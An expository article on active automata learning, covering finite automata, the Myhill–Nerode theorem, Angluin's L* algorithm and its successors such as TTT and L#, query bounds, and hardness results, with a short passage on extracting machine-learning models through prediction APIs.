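# Learning automata through queries, extracting them from neural networks, and copying language models

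## What is a finite automaton, and what can a learner ask about it?

Automata learning means working out the internal structure of a simple machine from its outward behaviour. The machine is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states, reads a sequence of symbols and then accepts or rejects it. Edward Moore posed the problem in 1956, but the number of steps his method needed grew exponentially with the size of the machine. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that a learner needs far fewer steps if it can choose questions for a teacher to answer. *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* (Fisman, 2018) describes how her algorithm, L*, has since been used to test bank card protocols, network software and car electronics. Researchers have also extended the idea to machines that output numbers, to trained neural networks and to simplified versions of language models.

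### Strings, languages and machines

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols; the one used here has only `a` and `b`. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and ε is the string with no symbols. Cutting a string at any point gives a prefix, the part before the cut, and a suffix, the part after it. For example, `abb` splits into the prefix `a` and the suffix `bb`, or into ε and `abb`. The notation *uv* means the string *u* followed by the string *v*. A language here is a set of strings, with no implication of grammar or meaning.

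A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each pair of a state and a symbol. The DFA begins in the start state and reads a string from left to right, applying the transition function at each symbol. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state and rejects the string otherwise. "Deterministic" means that there is always exactly one next state, so every string traces exactly one path. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it.

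The running example comes from *Model Learning*, a set of lecture slides by D'Souza (2020). It is the language of all strings over `a` and `b` with an even number of `a`'s and an even number of `b`'s. An automaton with four states can recognize it. Each state in the table below is named after a short string that leads to it.

| State | What the machine has read so far | Next state on `a` | Next state on `b` | Accepting? |
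|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε (start) | even `a`'s, even `b`'s | `a` | `b` | yes |
| `a` | odd `a`'s, even `b`'s | ε | `ab` | no |
| `b` | even `a`'s, odd `b`'s | `ab` | ε | no |
| `ab` | odd `a`'s, odd `b`'s | `b` | `a` | no |

On the string `abba`, the machine goes from state ε to `a`, to `ab`, back to `a` and back to ε, and accepts. Its current state is its only record of what it has read, so even after a million symbols it retains just two bits: whether the number of `a`'s is odd, and whether the number of `b`'s is odd.

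### A state is what a prefix implies about its continuations

The machine rejects both `a` and `b`, but adding the suffix `a` to each prefix distinguishes them, because `aa` is in the language and `ba` is not. Any DFA for this language must therefore be in different states after reading `a` and after reading `b`. If it were in the same state after both, reading the suffix `a` would take it to the same next state, so it would accept both `aa` and `ba` or reject both.

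By contrast, the prefixes `a` and `bab` look less alike, but no suffix can distinguish them. Whatever suffix follows, the two complete strings differ by exactly two `b`'s, which never changes whether the number of `b`'s is even. A machine can therefore treat the two prefixes the same way, and in the four-state machine both lead to the state `a`.

In general, two prefixes *u*₁ and *u*₂ are equivalent with respect to a language if, for every suffix *v*, either both *u*₁*v* and *u*₂*v* belong to the language or neither does. When some *v* breaks this condition, it distinguishes the two prefixes, in the terminology of Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*. The empty suffix counts too, so an accepted string is never equivalent to a rejected one. Equivalence sorts all possible strings into classes, and the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which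 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, connects these classes to machines:

- A language is regular if and only if it has finitely many equivalence classes.
- The number of classes equals the number of states in the smallest DFA for the language, and this minimal DFA is unique apart from the names of its states.

To prove this, suppose that a DFA with *n* states accepts the language. Two prefixes that lead to the same state are equivalent, because adding the same suffix to both gives the same result. So there are at most *n* classes. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, they can serve as the states of a DFA. The start state is the class of ε, reading a symbol *s* leads from the class of *u* to the class of *us*, and a class is accepting if its members belong to the language. The next state doesn't depend on which member *u* of the class we pick. If some suffix *v* distinguished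 *u*₁*s* from *u*₂*s*, then the suffix *sv* would distinguish *u*₁ from *u*₂, so they would not be in the same class.

In the running example, the prefixes ε, `a`, `b` and `ab` are pairwise inequivalent, so a DFA needs at least four states. Every other string has the same combination of odd and even counts as one of these four and is equivalent to it, so four states suffice. A DFA that counted the `a`'s modulo 4 instead of modulo 2 would accept the same strings with eight states. But the same continuations would lead to acceptance from its states for zero `a`'s and for two `a`'s, and merging every such pair gives the four-state machine again. The theorem also shows which languages no DFA can recognize. One example is the language of strings made of some number of `a`'s followed by equally many `b`'s. The prefixes `a`, `aa`, `aaa` and so on are all inequivalent because each needs a different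 number of `b`'s to complete it, so a DFA would need infinitely many states.

Fisman offers a picture of this that will be useful well beyond DFAs. Imagine an infinite table with a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix. The entry in row *u* and column *v* is 1 if *uv* is in the language and 0 if not. A row then records everything that the prefix implies about what may follow; the set of suffixes with a 1 in row *u* is the residual language of *u*. Equivalent prefixes have identical rows, and the language is regular exactly when the infinite table has only finitely many different rows. Here is a corner of the table for the running example:

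| Prefix | ε | `a` | `b` |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `a` | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `b` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `ab` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `aa` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `bab` | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows repeat earlier ones. Separating the four classes takes all three columns, because each suffix completes the prefixes of exactly one class. The row of `ab` contains only zeros because its shortest continuations in the language, such as another `ab`, have two symbols. For a language with *n* classes, *n* − 1 well-chosen columns are always enough, since each new column can split at least one group of rows that are still identical.

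A learner needs only one suffix to prove that two prefixes are different. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* call the prefixes that stand for states "access words" and the suffixes "test words". Their argument starts by showing that a set of mutually separated access words can never outnumber the states of the minimal DFA, so every separation is permanent progress towards a fixed total. However, two prefixes are the same only if they agree on all of the infinitely many suffixes, and no finite set of observations can prove that without a further assumption, such as a bound on the number of states.

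### Given examples and chosen questions

In passive learning, the learner is given a collection of strings it did not choose. In the earliest work, all the strings were assumed to belong to the language, by analogy with a child who hears only correct sentences. E. Mark Gold proved that under this assumption no method can identify every regular language, even with endless examples. For instance, a learner in the running example that has seen ε, `aa`, `bb` and `abab` cannot rule out that the language contains only these four strings.

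If the learner also sees strings outside the language, marked as such, Gold's negative result no longer applies and the regular languages become identifiable in the limit. But a finite sample can still omit a string needed to rule out a wrong machine. Suppose the sample contains ε, `aa`, `bb` and `abab` as accepted strings and `a`, `b` and `aab` as rejected ones. A two-state machine that accepts every string of even length agrees with all seven labels. It is smaller than the correct machine, so a learner that prefers simple explanations will choose it, and nothing in the sample will reveal that it wrongly accepts `ab`.

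One practical passive method is the RPNI algorithm of Oncina and García, which builds a tree with a path for each accepted string and then merges states for as long as the merged machine accepts none of the rejected strings. Fisman notes that it runs in polynomial time but may not return the smallest machine that fits the sample. Finding the smallest is computationally hard in general.

An active learner chooses the strings. After it arrives at the even-length machine, it can check which prefixes that machine sends to the same state. `a` and `b` are one such pair, and the sample contains `aa` but not `ba`, so the learner asks about `ba`. The answer is no, which differs from the answer for `aa`, so `a` and `b` must lead to different states. Each answer is one bit whether or not the learner chose the string, but choosing lets it test the exact pair of prefixes in doubt.

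### The two queries and the minimally adequate teacher

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, set out a small catalogue of questions that a learner might put to a teacher who knows the target. Two of them matter most here:

- A *membership query* names a string and asks whether it is in the language. The answer is yes or no.
- An *equivalence query* proposes a whole hypothesis, in this case a DFA, and asks whether it is correct. The answer is either yes or a counterexample, a string on which the hypothesis and the target disagree.

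If the learner proposes the even-length machine, the teacher might return `ab`, which the machine wrongly accepts. It could also return a longer, less convenient string such as `aababb`, which has three of each letter. If the learner proposes a machine that rejects everything, the teacher might return `aa`, which that machine wrongly rejects. Angluin lets the teacher choose any counterexample, so a learning method counts as successful only if it works whichever ones it receives.

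Angluin's 1987 paper calls a teacher who answers both kinds of query a "minimally adequate teacher". With such a teacher, L* finds the minimal DFA in polynomial time, whereas neither kind of query is enough by itself for efficient learning. Membership queries can establish that prefixes differ, but the learner can stop only when a "yes" to an equivalence query confirms that all the prefixes it has treated as the same are equivalent. *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025), a paper on a widely used software library for automata learning, describes this framework as still the usual one.

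A human expert could be the teacher, though Angluin noted two difficulties. An expert can classify cases that the learner makes up, but in a domain like X-rays of possible tumours, the learner would have to synthesise realistic images to ask about. It may also be unreasonable to expect an expert to answer equivalence queries correctly. As a substitute for these queries, she suggested drawing random examples and checking the hypothesis against them. If a hypothesis errs on at least 1% of examples, weighted by how often they occur, then 500 independent draws all miss the errors with probability at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. This gives a weaker guarantee, because the final hypothesis is only probably and approximately correct, and only for the distribution that supplied the examples.

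The teacher can also be a program under test. To answer a membership query, one resets the program, gives it the input and observes the result. Equivalence queries are again the difficulty. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) points out that whether a program is equivalent to an automaton is undecidable, so applications approximate the answer, usually with a finite batch of tests. This approximation has been good enough to find real faults. A review article that D'Souza reproduces in his slides describes how Chalupar and colleagues built a Lego robot to press the keys of a card reader for internet banking. The learner produced a four-state machine, of a type that emits an output at every step rather than only a verdict at the end, and this machine revealed a security flaw. The model of the reader's next version had three states and no flaw of that kind. In another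 study from the same article, learning the protocol on a bank card took 855 to 1,696 queries and tests per card, and the models had four to eight states.

A trained neural network can take the same role. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector of real numbers at each step. The network can classify any string, which answers membership queries, but the paper, too, has to approximate equivalence queries. Because the vector can take a practically unlimited number of values, the network amounts to a deterministic machine with possibly infinitely many states, and there may be no DFA that matches it exactly.

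The same reasoning applies to a model that its owner wants to keep secret. A company that sells predictions over the internet answers inputs of the customer's choosing, so it acts as a teacher even if it doesn't intend to. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested such attacks on commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied a logistic regression model on Amazon's service with 650 queries and a decision tree on BigML's with 1,150, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. These attacks used the confidence values that the services returned with each label. With labels alone, which is the membership-query setting, the researchers still reached more than 99% agreement for several types of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. *Exploring Connections Between Active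 Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) explicitly links model extraction to learning theory by treating the attacker as an active learner that can make up its own inputs rather than having to pick from naturally occurring data. These services don't answer equivalence queries, so whoever copies a model has to check the copy against the original on further inputs. Tramèr and colleagues used held-out data and random inputs, and found that 10,000 random inputs gave a stable estimate of how often the two models disagreed.

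## How does the L* algorithm rebuild an automaton from answers?

L* uses a finite part of the infinite table that Fisman describes, which has a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix. The learner starts with one column and a few rows, fills in the cells with membership queries, and adds rows and columns until the distinct rows correspond to the states of the target machine. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later simplified Angluin's 1987 procedure so that each counterexample adds a single column. The University of Oxford notes use this simpler version.

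### The observation table

The learner keeps its answers in an observation table. The upper rows belong to *state prefixes*, each standing for one state of the machine the learner is building. The lower rows belong to *extensions*, which are state prefixes plus one more symbol, and show where the transitions lead. The columns are suffixes, and the entries are 1 or 0 as in the infinite table.

drmaciver, in *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata*, describes a row as a fingerprint of its prefix. Two prefixes with the same fingerprint may still be inequivalent, if the table lacks the suffix that would distinguish them.

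The learner can read a DFA off the table when two conditions hold:

- *Separation*: no two state prefixes have the same row.
- *Closedness*: every extension has the same row as some state prefix.

The hypothesis then has the state prefixes as its states and ε as its start state. When the machine reads a symbol *s* in state *u*, it moves to the state prefix whose row matches the row of *us*. Closedness guarantees that such a prefix exists, and separation guarantees that it is unique. A state is accepting if its entry in column ε is 1.

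The whole algorithm is a loop:

1. Start with ε as the only state prefix and the only suffix.
2. If the row of some extension matches no state prefix, promote that extension to a state prefix, add its own extensions and fill in the new cells. Repeat until the table is closed.
3. Build the hypothesis and ask an equivalence query. If the answer is yes, stop.
4. If the answer is a counterexample, use it to find one new suffix and one new state prefix, then go back to step 2.

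### A complete run

The target is again the language of strings with an even number of `a`'s and an even number of `b`'s. The learner first asks about ε, `a` and `b`, and only ε is in the language. The row of `a` doesn't match the row of ε, so the learner promotes `a` and asks about its extensions `aa` and `ab`. The table is now closed:

| Prefix | ε | Role |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | state |
| `a` | 0 | state |
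| `b` | 0 | matches `a` |
| `aa` | 1 | matches ε |
| `ab` | 0 | matches `a` |

The first hypothesis has two states. From ε, both symbols lead to state `a`. From state `a`, the symbol `a` leads back to ε and the symbol `b` leaves the machine in state `a`. The learner proposes this machine, and the teacher returns `bb`, which the machine wrongly rejects.

To find the faulty transition, the learner replaces the part of `bb` that the machine has read with the state it has reached. Before the machine reads anything, the string is `bb`, which is in the language. After one symbol the machine is in state `a` with `b` still to read, and this gives the string `ab`, which is not in the language. If `b` and `a` were equivalent, as the hypothesis assumed, then `bb` and `ab` would get the same answer. So the suffix `b` distinguishes them. The learner adds `b` as a column and makes the prefix `b` a state:

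| Prefix | ε | `b` | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0 | state |
| `a` | 0 | 0 | state |
| `b` | 0 | 1 | state |
| `aa` | 1 | 0 | matches ε |
| `ab` | 0 | 0 | matches `a` |
| `ba` | 0 | 0 | matches `a` |
| `bb` | 1 | 0 | matches ε |

This table is closed, and the second hypothesis has three states. It agrees with the target on every string of up to two symbols, but it accepts `aba`, which has only one `b`. On that string the machine goes from ε to `a`, stays in `a` on reading `b`, and returns to ε. The learner again substitutes states for what the machine has read. After one symbol the string is `a` followed by `ba`, which is still `aba` and not in the language. After two symbols it is `a` followed by `a`, and `aa` is in the language. The answer changed at the second transition, so the machine was wrong to stay in state `a`. The remaining suffix, `a`, distinguishes `ab` from `a`. The learner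 adds it as a column and makes `ab` the fourth state:

| Prefix | ε | `b` | `a` | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0 | 0 | state |
| `a` | 0 | 0 | 1 | state |
| `b` | 0 | 1 | 0 | state |
| `ab` | 0 | 0 | 0 | state |
| `aa` | 1 | 0 | 0 | matches ε |
| `ba` | 0 | 0 | 0 | matches `ab` |
| `bb` | 1 | 0 | 0 | matches ε |
| `aba` | 0 | 1 | 0 | matches `b` |
| `abb` | 0 | 0 | 1 | matches `a` |

The third hypothesis is the correct four-state machine, and the teacher answers yes.

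The final table has 27 cells but only 19 different strings, because some cells share a string. For example, row `a` with column `b` and row `ab` with column ε both correspond to `ab`. The learner doesn't need to ask about `bb` and `aba`, because both were counterexamples, so the right answer for each is the opposite of the hypothesis's answer. The run therefore takes 17 membership queries (five for the first table, five for the second and seven for the third) and three equivalence queries. The substituted strings `ab` and `aa` needed no new queries, since the learner had already asked about both.

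### Finding the error in a long counterexample

The same substitution works for any counterexample. Let *w* be a counterexample with *m* symbols, and let *qᵢ* be the prefix for the state that the hypothesis reaches after the first *i* symbols. For each *i*, the learner considers the string made of *qᵢ* followed by the remaining *m* − *i* symbols of *w*. This string is *w* when *i* = 0 and *qₘ* when *i* = *m*. The hypothesis accepts *w* exactly when *qₘ* is in the language. Since it classifies *w* incorrectly, only one of *w* and *qₘ* is in the language, so the membership answer must change somewhere between *i* = 0 and *i* = *m*.

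Suppose the answer changes between *i* − 1 and *i*. Let *s* be the *i*-th symbol of *w*, and let *v* be everything after it. Then *qᵢ*₋₁*sv* and *qᵢv* get different answers, even though the hypothesis moves from *qᵢ*₋₁ to *qᵢ* on reading *s*. So *v* distinguishes *qᵢ*₋₁*s* from *qᵢ*. Before *v* is added as a column, *qᵢ* is the only state prefix whose row matches the row of *qᵢ*₋₁*s*. Afterward, none matches, so *qᵢ*₋₁*s* can become a state.

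Rivest and Schapire find the change by binary search, starting with a test of the middle position. If the answer there agrees with the answer for *w*, there is a change in the second half, and otherwise there is one in the first half. As drmaciver points out, the answers don't need to be sorted. They may flip back and forth many times along the string, but the search needs only one adjacent pair with different answers, and the answers at the two ends of its range always differ. Isberner and Steffen (2014), in *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*, say the search takes a number of membership queries proportional to log *m*. They also warn that the method is tricky to implement and that some people have disputed its correctness.

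For example, suppose the teacher had answered the first hypothesis with a string of eight `b`'s instead of `bb`. The hypothesis moves to state `a` on the first `b` and stays there. The learner tests positions 4, 2 and 1. Each query is an `a` followed by `b`'s, which is not in the language, so three queries locate the fault in the first transition. The new suffix is the remaining seven `b`'s. It separates the same prefixes as the single `b` did, but every cell in its column requires a query of at least seven symbols.

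### Why the learner must finish

Suppose the minimal DFA for the target has *n* states. The state prefixes all have different rows, so no two are equivalent, and there are never more than *n* of them.

The learner starts with one state prefix, and every counterexample adds at least one more. The teacher can therefore return at most *n* − 1 counterexamples, and the learner asks at most *n* equivalence queries. Once the table is closed and has *n* state prefixes, the hypothesis must be correct, because a counterexample would add another prefix and there can be at most *n*. The learner stops only when the teacher confirms its hypothesis, so the machine it returns is correct. That machine is also minimal, because it has at most *n* states and any correct machine needs at least *n*.

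A counterexample may produce more than one state. The University of Oxford notes run the algorithm on the language of strings in which the number of `b`'s leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The first hypothesis has one state and rejects everything, and the teacher returns `bbb`. The second has two states and still rejects everything, so the teacher can return `bbb` again. This time the learner adds the prefix `bb`, then finds that the extension `bbb` matches none of its three states. It adds `bbb` as a fourth state, and the resulting machine is correct. The learner can use the same counterexample twice because it extracts only one suffix each time.

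### Angluin's original version and the query bounds

In Angluin's original algorithm, the learner adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper rows of the table, without looking for the faulty transition. Aparanji's slides, *Angluin's Algorithm for Learning Regular Sets*, use the same even-even language and describe the upper rows as a prefix-closed set, which contains every prefix of each of its members. The columns are suffix-closed, meaning they contain every suffix of each member.

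With this method several upper rows can be identical, so the table must also be *consistent*. If two upper prefixes have the same row, adding the same symbol to both must always produce prefixes that also share a row. Otherwise a state in the hypothesis would have two different next states for the same symbol.

In the running example, the counterexample `bb` adds `b` and `bb` to the upper rows. At this point the only column is ε, and `a` and `b` both have the row 0. But `aa` is in the language and `ba` is not, so the table is inconsistent. The learner repairs it by adding the suffix `a`, which gives `a` and `b` different rows. In general, if the suffix *v* distinguishes two prefixes after *s* is appended to both, then *sv* distinguishes the prefixes themselves. If the teacher answers the next hypothesis with `abb`, the learner ends with six upper rows for four states and a table of 39 cells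 instead of 27.

The extra rows matter much more when counterexamples are long. Let *k* be the number of symbols in the alphabet and *m* the length of the longest counterexample. There are at most *n* − 1 counterexamples, and each adds up to *m* upper rows. Closing the table adds at most *n* − 1 more, so together with ε there are at most *n* + *m*(*n* − 1) upper rows. Each has *k* extensions, and there are at most *n* columns, because each new column increases the number of different rows. In the simpler version there are only *n* upper rows, and the binary searches add a small separate cost:

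| Version | Upper rows | Bound on membership queries |
|---|---|---|
| Angluin's original | *n* + *m*(*n* − 1) | (*k* + 1)(*n* + *m*(*n* − 1))*n*, of order *kmn*² |
| Rivest and Schapire's | *n* | (*k* + 1)*n*² + *n* log₂ *m*, up to rounding |

For a target with 100 states, an alphabet of 10 symbols and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, the first bound is about 109 million queries and the second about 111,000, both in the worst case. A closed table can have far fewer columns than states, since *t* columns allow up to 2ᵗ different rows.

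If the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample, *m* is bounded in terms of *n*, because two DFAs that disagree do so on some string shorter than their combined number of states. Both bounds then become polynomials in *n* and *k* alone. A teacher that looks for counterexamples by random testing may return very long ones, in which case it helps a great deal that *m* appears only inside a logarithm.

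### Trees instead of tables

A table is also wasteful because the learner fills in an entire row to find out where a transition leads, even if the first cell already identifies the state. In the final table above, ε is the only state with a 1 in the first column. Once the learner knows that `aa` is in the language, the row for `aa` can only match ε, so the other two cells in that row are unnecessary.

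Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani replaced the table's columns with a discrimination tree. Each inner node holds a suffix, each branch corresponds to an answer, and each leaf holds a state. In the running example, the root tests the suffix ε, and a yes leads to the state ε. A no leads to a node that tests `b`, where a yes leads to the state `b`. After a second no, the suffix `a` separates the state `a` from the state `ab`. To classify an extension, the learner starts at the root and follows the answers down to a leaf. The extension `aa` takes one query, `aba` takes two and `abb` takes three. All five extensions take 10 queries, while the table has 15 cells for them.

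The number of queries the tree saves depends on its shape. In a balanced tree with *n* leaves, each classification takes about log₂ *n* queries. If the tree is a single chain, a classification can take *n* − 1 queries, so the worst case is still of order *kn*².

The TTT algorithm, which Malte Isberner, Falk Howar and Bernhard Steffen published in 2014, shortens the long suffixes that come from long counterexamples. It is named after the three trees it keeps: one for the state prefixes, one for telling states apart and one that stores the suffixes compactly. TTT first uses a long suffix to split a state in two, and later replaces that suffix with a shorter one where it can, using the same rule as the consistency repair. In the example with eight `b`'s, the suffix of seven `b`'s separates the prefixes `a` and `b`. Adding one `b` to these prefixes gives `ab` and `bb`, which the empty suffix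 separates. The suffix `b` is therefore enough to separate `a` and `b`, and the learner no longer has to add seven symbols to every string it classifies.

Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, removed both the table and the discrimination tree. Their algorithm, L#, stores every answer in one observation tree, whose paths are the strings the learner has asked about. Two prefixes are *apart* if the tree already contains a suffix that distinguishes them. The state prefixes form the *basis* and are all apart from one another, and their extensions form the *frontier*. The learner applies the first of these rules that fits:

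1. If a frontier prefix is apart from every basis prefix, move it into the basis. This takes no query.
2. If the answer for a frontier prefix itself is missing, ask for it.
3. If a frontier prefix could still match two basis prefixes, take a suffix that distinguishes those two and ask about the frontier prefix followed by that suffix.
4. If every frontier prefix has exactly one possible match, build the hypothesis and ask an equivalence query.

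Rule 3 always eliminates at least one possible match for the frontier prefix, because the two basis prefixes gave different answers for the suffix and the new answer can't agree with both. Suppose the basis contains ε, `a` and `b`, and the frontier prefix `ab` could still match `a` or `b`. The suffix `a` distinguishes them because `aa` is in the language and `ba` is not. The learner asks whether `aba` is in the language, and the answer is no, which rules out `a`. The learner then provisionally identifies `ab` with `b`, which is wrong, and a later counterexample such as `abb` corrects it.

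L# records only differences between prefixes, since these are all that a finite set of answers can prove. It also tests a suffix only where the result can eliminate a candidate, whereas a new column in a table must be filled in for every row. Vaandrager and colleagues claim that L# needs asymptotically the same number of queries in the worst case as the best earlier algorithms. They found their Rust prototype competitive with existing algorithms, and its performance improved when they added queries in which each next symbol depends on the outputs so far.

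### A machine-checked query count

Researchers usually prove bounds like these on paper. Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, proved one for L# in Agda, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. He knows of no earlier machine-checked treatment of active automata learning.

The main difficulty was that the bound depends on the number of states in the hidden automaton, which the learner never sees and the teacher may not have chosen yet. Wissmann illustrates this with a game in which the learner guesses a number and hears "too high" or "too low". An adversarial teacher can keep a range of possible numbers instead of fixing one, and always give the answer that leaves the larger part of the range. Its answers are all consistent with some number, and if the range starts with *r* numbers, it can force any learner to make more than ⌊log₂ *r*⌋ guesses.

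Wissmann therefore keeps track of every target automaton that the answers still allow, rather than referring to a single hidden one. He models the learner as a kind of automaton whose state is the information it has gathered so far. He shows that the number of queries so far is below each remaining target's own bound. When the count reaches the bound for some automaton, either the teacher has accepted a hypothesis or its answers have ruled that automaton out.

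To show that L# satisfies this condition, he assigns a progress score to everything the learner has established. The score rises when the learner records the output of a frontier prefix, eliminates a candidate match or adds a basis prefix, and steps of the binary search count as well. Every query increases the score, and the size of the target limits how high it can go. For Mealy machines, which emit an output on every transition, the result is that L# needs at most

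(*k* + 1)*n*(*n* + 1) + (*n* + 1)⌈log₂ *m*⌉ + 1

queries, counting membership and equivalence queries together. For 100 states, 10 inputs and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, this comes to 112,111. With counterexamples of up to a million symbols it is 113,121. The earlier paper proof gave only the order of growth, *kn*² + *n* log *m*, without these exact factors. The bound is also the same whether the teacher reports every output along a string or only the last one, although the first kind of answer contains much more information.

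Wissmann also formalised a result that Angluin had sketched, that no learner can manage with polynomially many queries if the teacher rejects wrong hypotheses without giving counterexamples. A language whose only string has length ℓ has a DFA with ℓ + 2 states, but there are *k*^ℓ possible strings over an alphabet of *k* letters. The teacher can answer no to every query, and each no rules out at most one string.

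The formalisation has more than 8,000 lines of code. Wissmann wrote the main specification of L# by hand, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable produced some of the proof details. Agda checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so a reader mainly has to examine the definitions and the theorem statements. A similar formalisation of L* is left for future work.

### When some answers don't matter

All of these algorithms assume that every membership query has a yes or no answer. In some applications, however, it doesn't matter whether the machine accepts certain strings. Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026) adapted L# to this case in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*. The target is two languages with no string in common. A DFA *separates* them if it accepts every string in the first and rejects every string in the second, and it may accept or reject any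 other string. The aim is to find a separating DFA with as few states as possible.

For example, let the first language be the even-even language and the second contain all strings of odd length. A string like `ab` is in neither, so the teacher answers "don't care". Recognizing the even-even language exactly takes four states, but two are enough here, because the machine that accepts all strings of even length separates the two languages.

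"Don't care" answers undermine rule 3 of L#, because the learner may ask a question that should eliminate a candidate and learn nothing from the answer. Several machines can then fit the observation tree, so the learner cannot read one off directly. Laumen and colleagues use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. The solver looks for a DFA with at most a given number of states that agrees with every definite answer in the tree. If none exists, the learner raises the limit by one. Otherwise, it asks the teacher whether the DFA separates the two languages, and adds any counterexample to the tree. The learner also raises the limit when it finds a set of prefixes, all apart from one another, that is larger than the limit, since each prefix needs its own state. The limit goes up only when no DFA within the old limit can be correct, so the final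 DFA is minimal.

In their run on the example, the learner finds that the machine must accept ε and `aa`, must reject `a` and `b`, and may do either with `ab`. Two different two-state machines fit these answers. The solver happens to return the wrong one, the teacher gives the counterexample `bb`, and the solver's next proposal is correct.

On 1,900 benchmarks from random DFAs with 4 to 23 states, the algorithm finished 1,805 within the limit of 200 seconds per benchmark. An earlier algorithm based on L*, by Moeller and colleagues, finished 1,073. The solver took more than 95% of the running time on most benchmarks. A passive method by Heule and Verwer solved every benchmark with up to 21 states within the same limit, but it receives all the data at the start, which Laumen and colleagues consider easier in practice.

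Laumen and colleagues also used the algorithm to describe software bugs. One test program is an online store that crashes when a customer removes an item from the cart after adding it twice. A DFA that accepts exactly the inputs leading to the crash needs 20 states, because it must also track other details, such as logins and logouts. With an incomplete teacher, the learner found a concise machine that describes only the bug. On control software from the chip-equipment maker ASML, the algorithm found a four-state description of one bug in 75 seconds, while an earlier L*-based method took 18,824 seconds and returned nine states. In another case, the new algorithm returned six states and the earlier method four. Laumen and colleagues attribute such cases to the randomised tests they used in place of a perfect teacher. These tests can miss a counterexample and so accept a machine that is too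 small.

The algorithm gives up the polynomial guarantee in exchange for this flexibility. Deciding whether a separating DFA of a given size exists is NP-hard even when both languages are regular, and the proven bound on the number of queries is exponential in the size of the resulting DFA. It is an open problem whether another algorithm could succeed with polynomially many queries of these two kinds. When every answer is a definite yes or no, Laumen and colleagues expect the original L# to need far fewer queries than their version.

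## Why does the learner need more than membership queries?

L* uses both membership and equivalence queries. With only one of the two, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the machine. A learner that worked quickly from given examples alone would have to solve problems that researchers believe are intractable.

### Given examples alone

A learner can always build a DFA that fits a sample, for example a tree with one path for every string, but such a machine only memorises the labels. Finding a small one is hard. In 1978 Gold proved that finding the smallest DFA consistent with a sample is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

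Kearns and Valiant describe later extensions of this result in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*. Li and Vazirani showed that the problem stays NP-hard even if the learner may return a DFA 9/8 the size of the smallest. Pitt and Warmuth allowed the learner *n*² states, or any other fixed power of *n*, for a target with *n* states. They showed that even then no efficient learner exists unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly, which most researchers doubt.

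All three results require the learner's answer to be a DFA of limited size. That requirement alone can make learning hard. Kearns and Valiant point to a class of logical formulas that is NP-hard to learn if the answer must have the same form as the target, but easy if the learner may use a different kind of formula. So a learner might still predict the labels of new strings well with something other than a small DFA.

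Kearns and Valiant closed this gap with an argument from cryptography. In a public-key system, Alice publishes a program that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, and keeps the decryption key secret. An eavesdropper can run the program on messages she chooses. Each run gives her an encrypted message along with its decryption, which is a labelled example of the decryption function. If she could learn that function from examples, she could read Alice's messages. The function also has a compact description, since Alice can compute it easily with her key. Kearns and Valiant extended this argument to DFAs, including those that accept only strings of a single length. An efficient learner for them would break RSA, even if its predictions were only slightly better than coin flips and whatever form its hypothesis took.

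This result assumes that such cryptosystems are secure. It concerns learners that must succeed for every DFA and every distribution of examples, so it doesn't show that a typical DFA is hard to learn from typical data. It also doesn't apply to a learner that chooses its own strings. L* with random tests, described below, learns these same DFAs efficiently.

Angluin and Michael Kharitonov showed in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that, under similar assumptions, no efficient learner can predict unions or intersections of several DFAs, even with membership queries. Each such combination is a regular language, but its smallest DFA can be exponentially larger than the original DFAs, so the guarantee for L* is of little use.

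### Membership queries alone

The single-string language from Wissmann's proof is also hard for a learner with only membership queries. Suppose its one string is a secret 20-bit password. The minimal DFA has 22 states. Of these, 21 record how many symbols of the password the machine has read correctly, from 0 to 20, and the last rejects everything else. The learner can only rule out the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible passwords one at a time, so it needs 1,048,575 queries in the worst case and about half a million on average for a password chosen at random.

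Knowing that the machine has at most 22 states doesn't help the learner, because every candidate has exactly 22. Without such a bound, the learner could never safely stop, because a longer password would always be possible.

A single counterexample removes the difficulty. L* first asks about the empty string, `0` and `1`, gets three "no" answers and proposes a DFA that rejects everything. The only possible counterexample is the password. Rivest and Schapire's version needs at most about 1,560 membership queries to learn the whole machine. Membership queries work well for learning the structure around an interesting string, but finding such a string may take exponentially many of them.

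### Equivalence queries alone

A learner with only equivalence queries can find the password by proposing the DFA that rejects everything, because the teacher must then return the password as a counterexample. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) therefore uses a different family of languages to show that equivalence queries alone are also insufficient.

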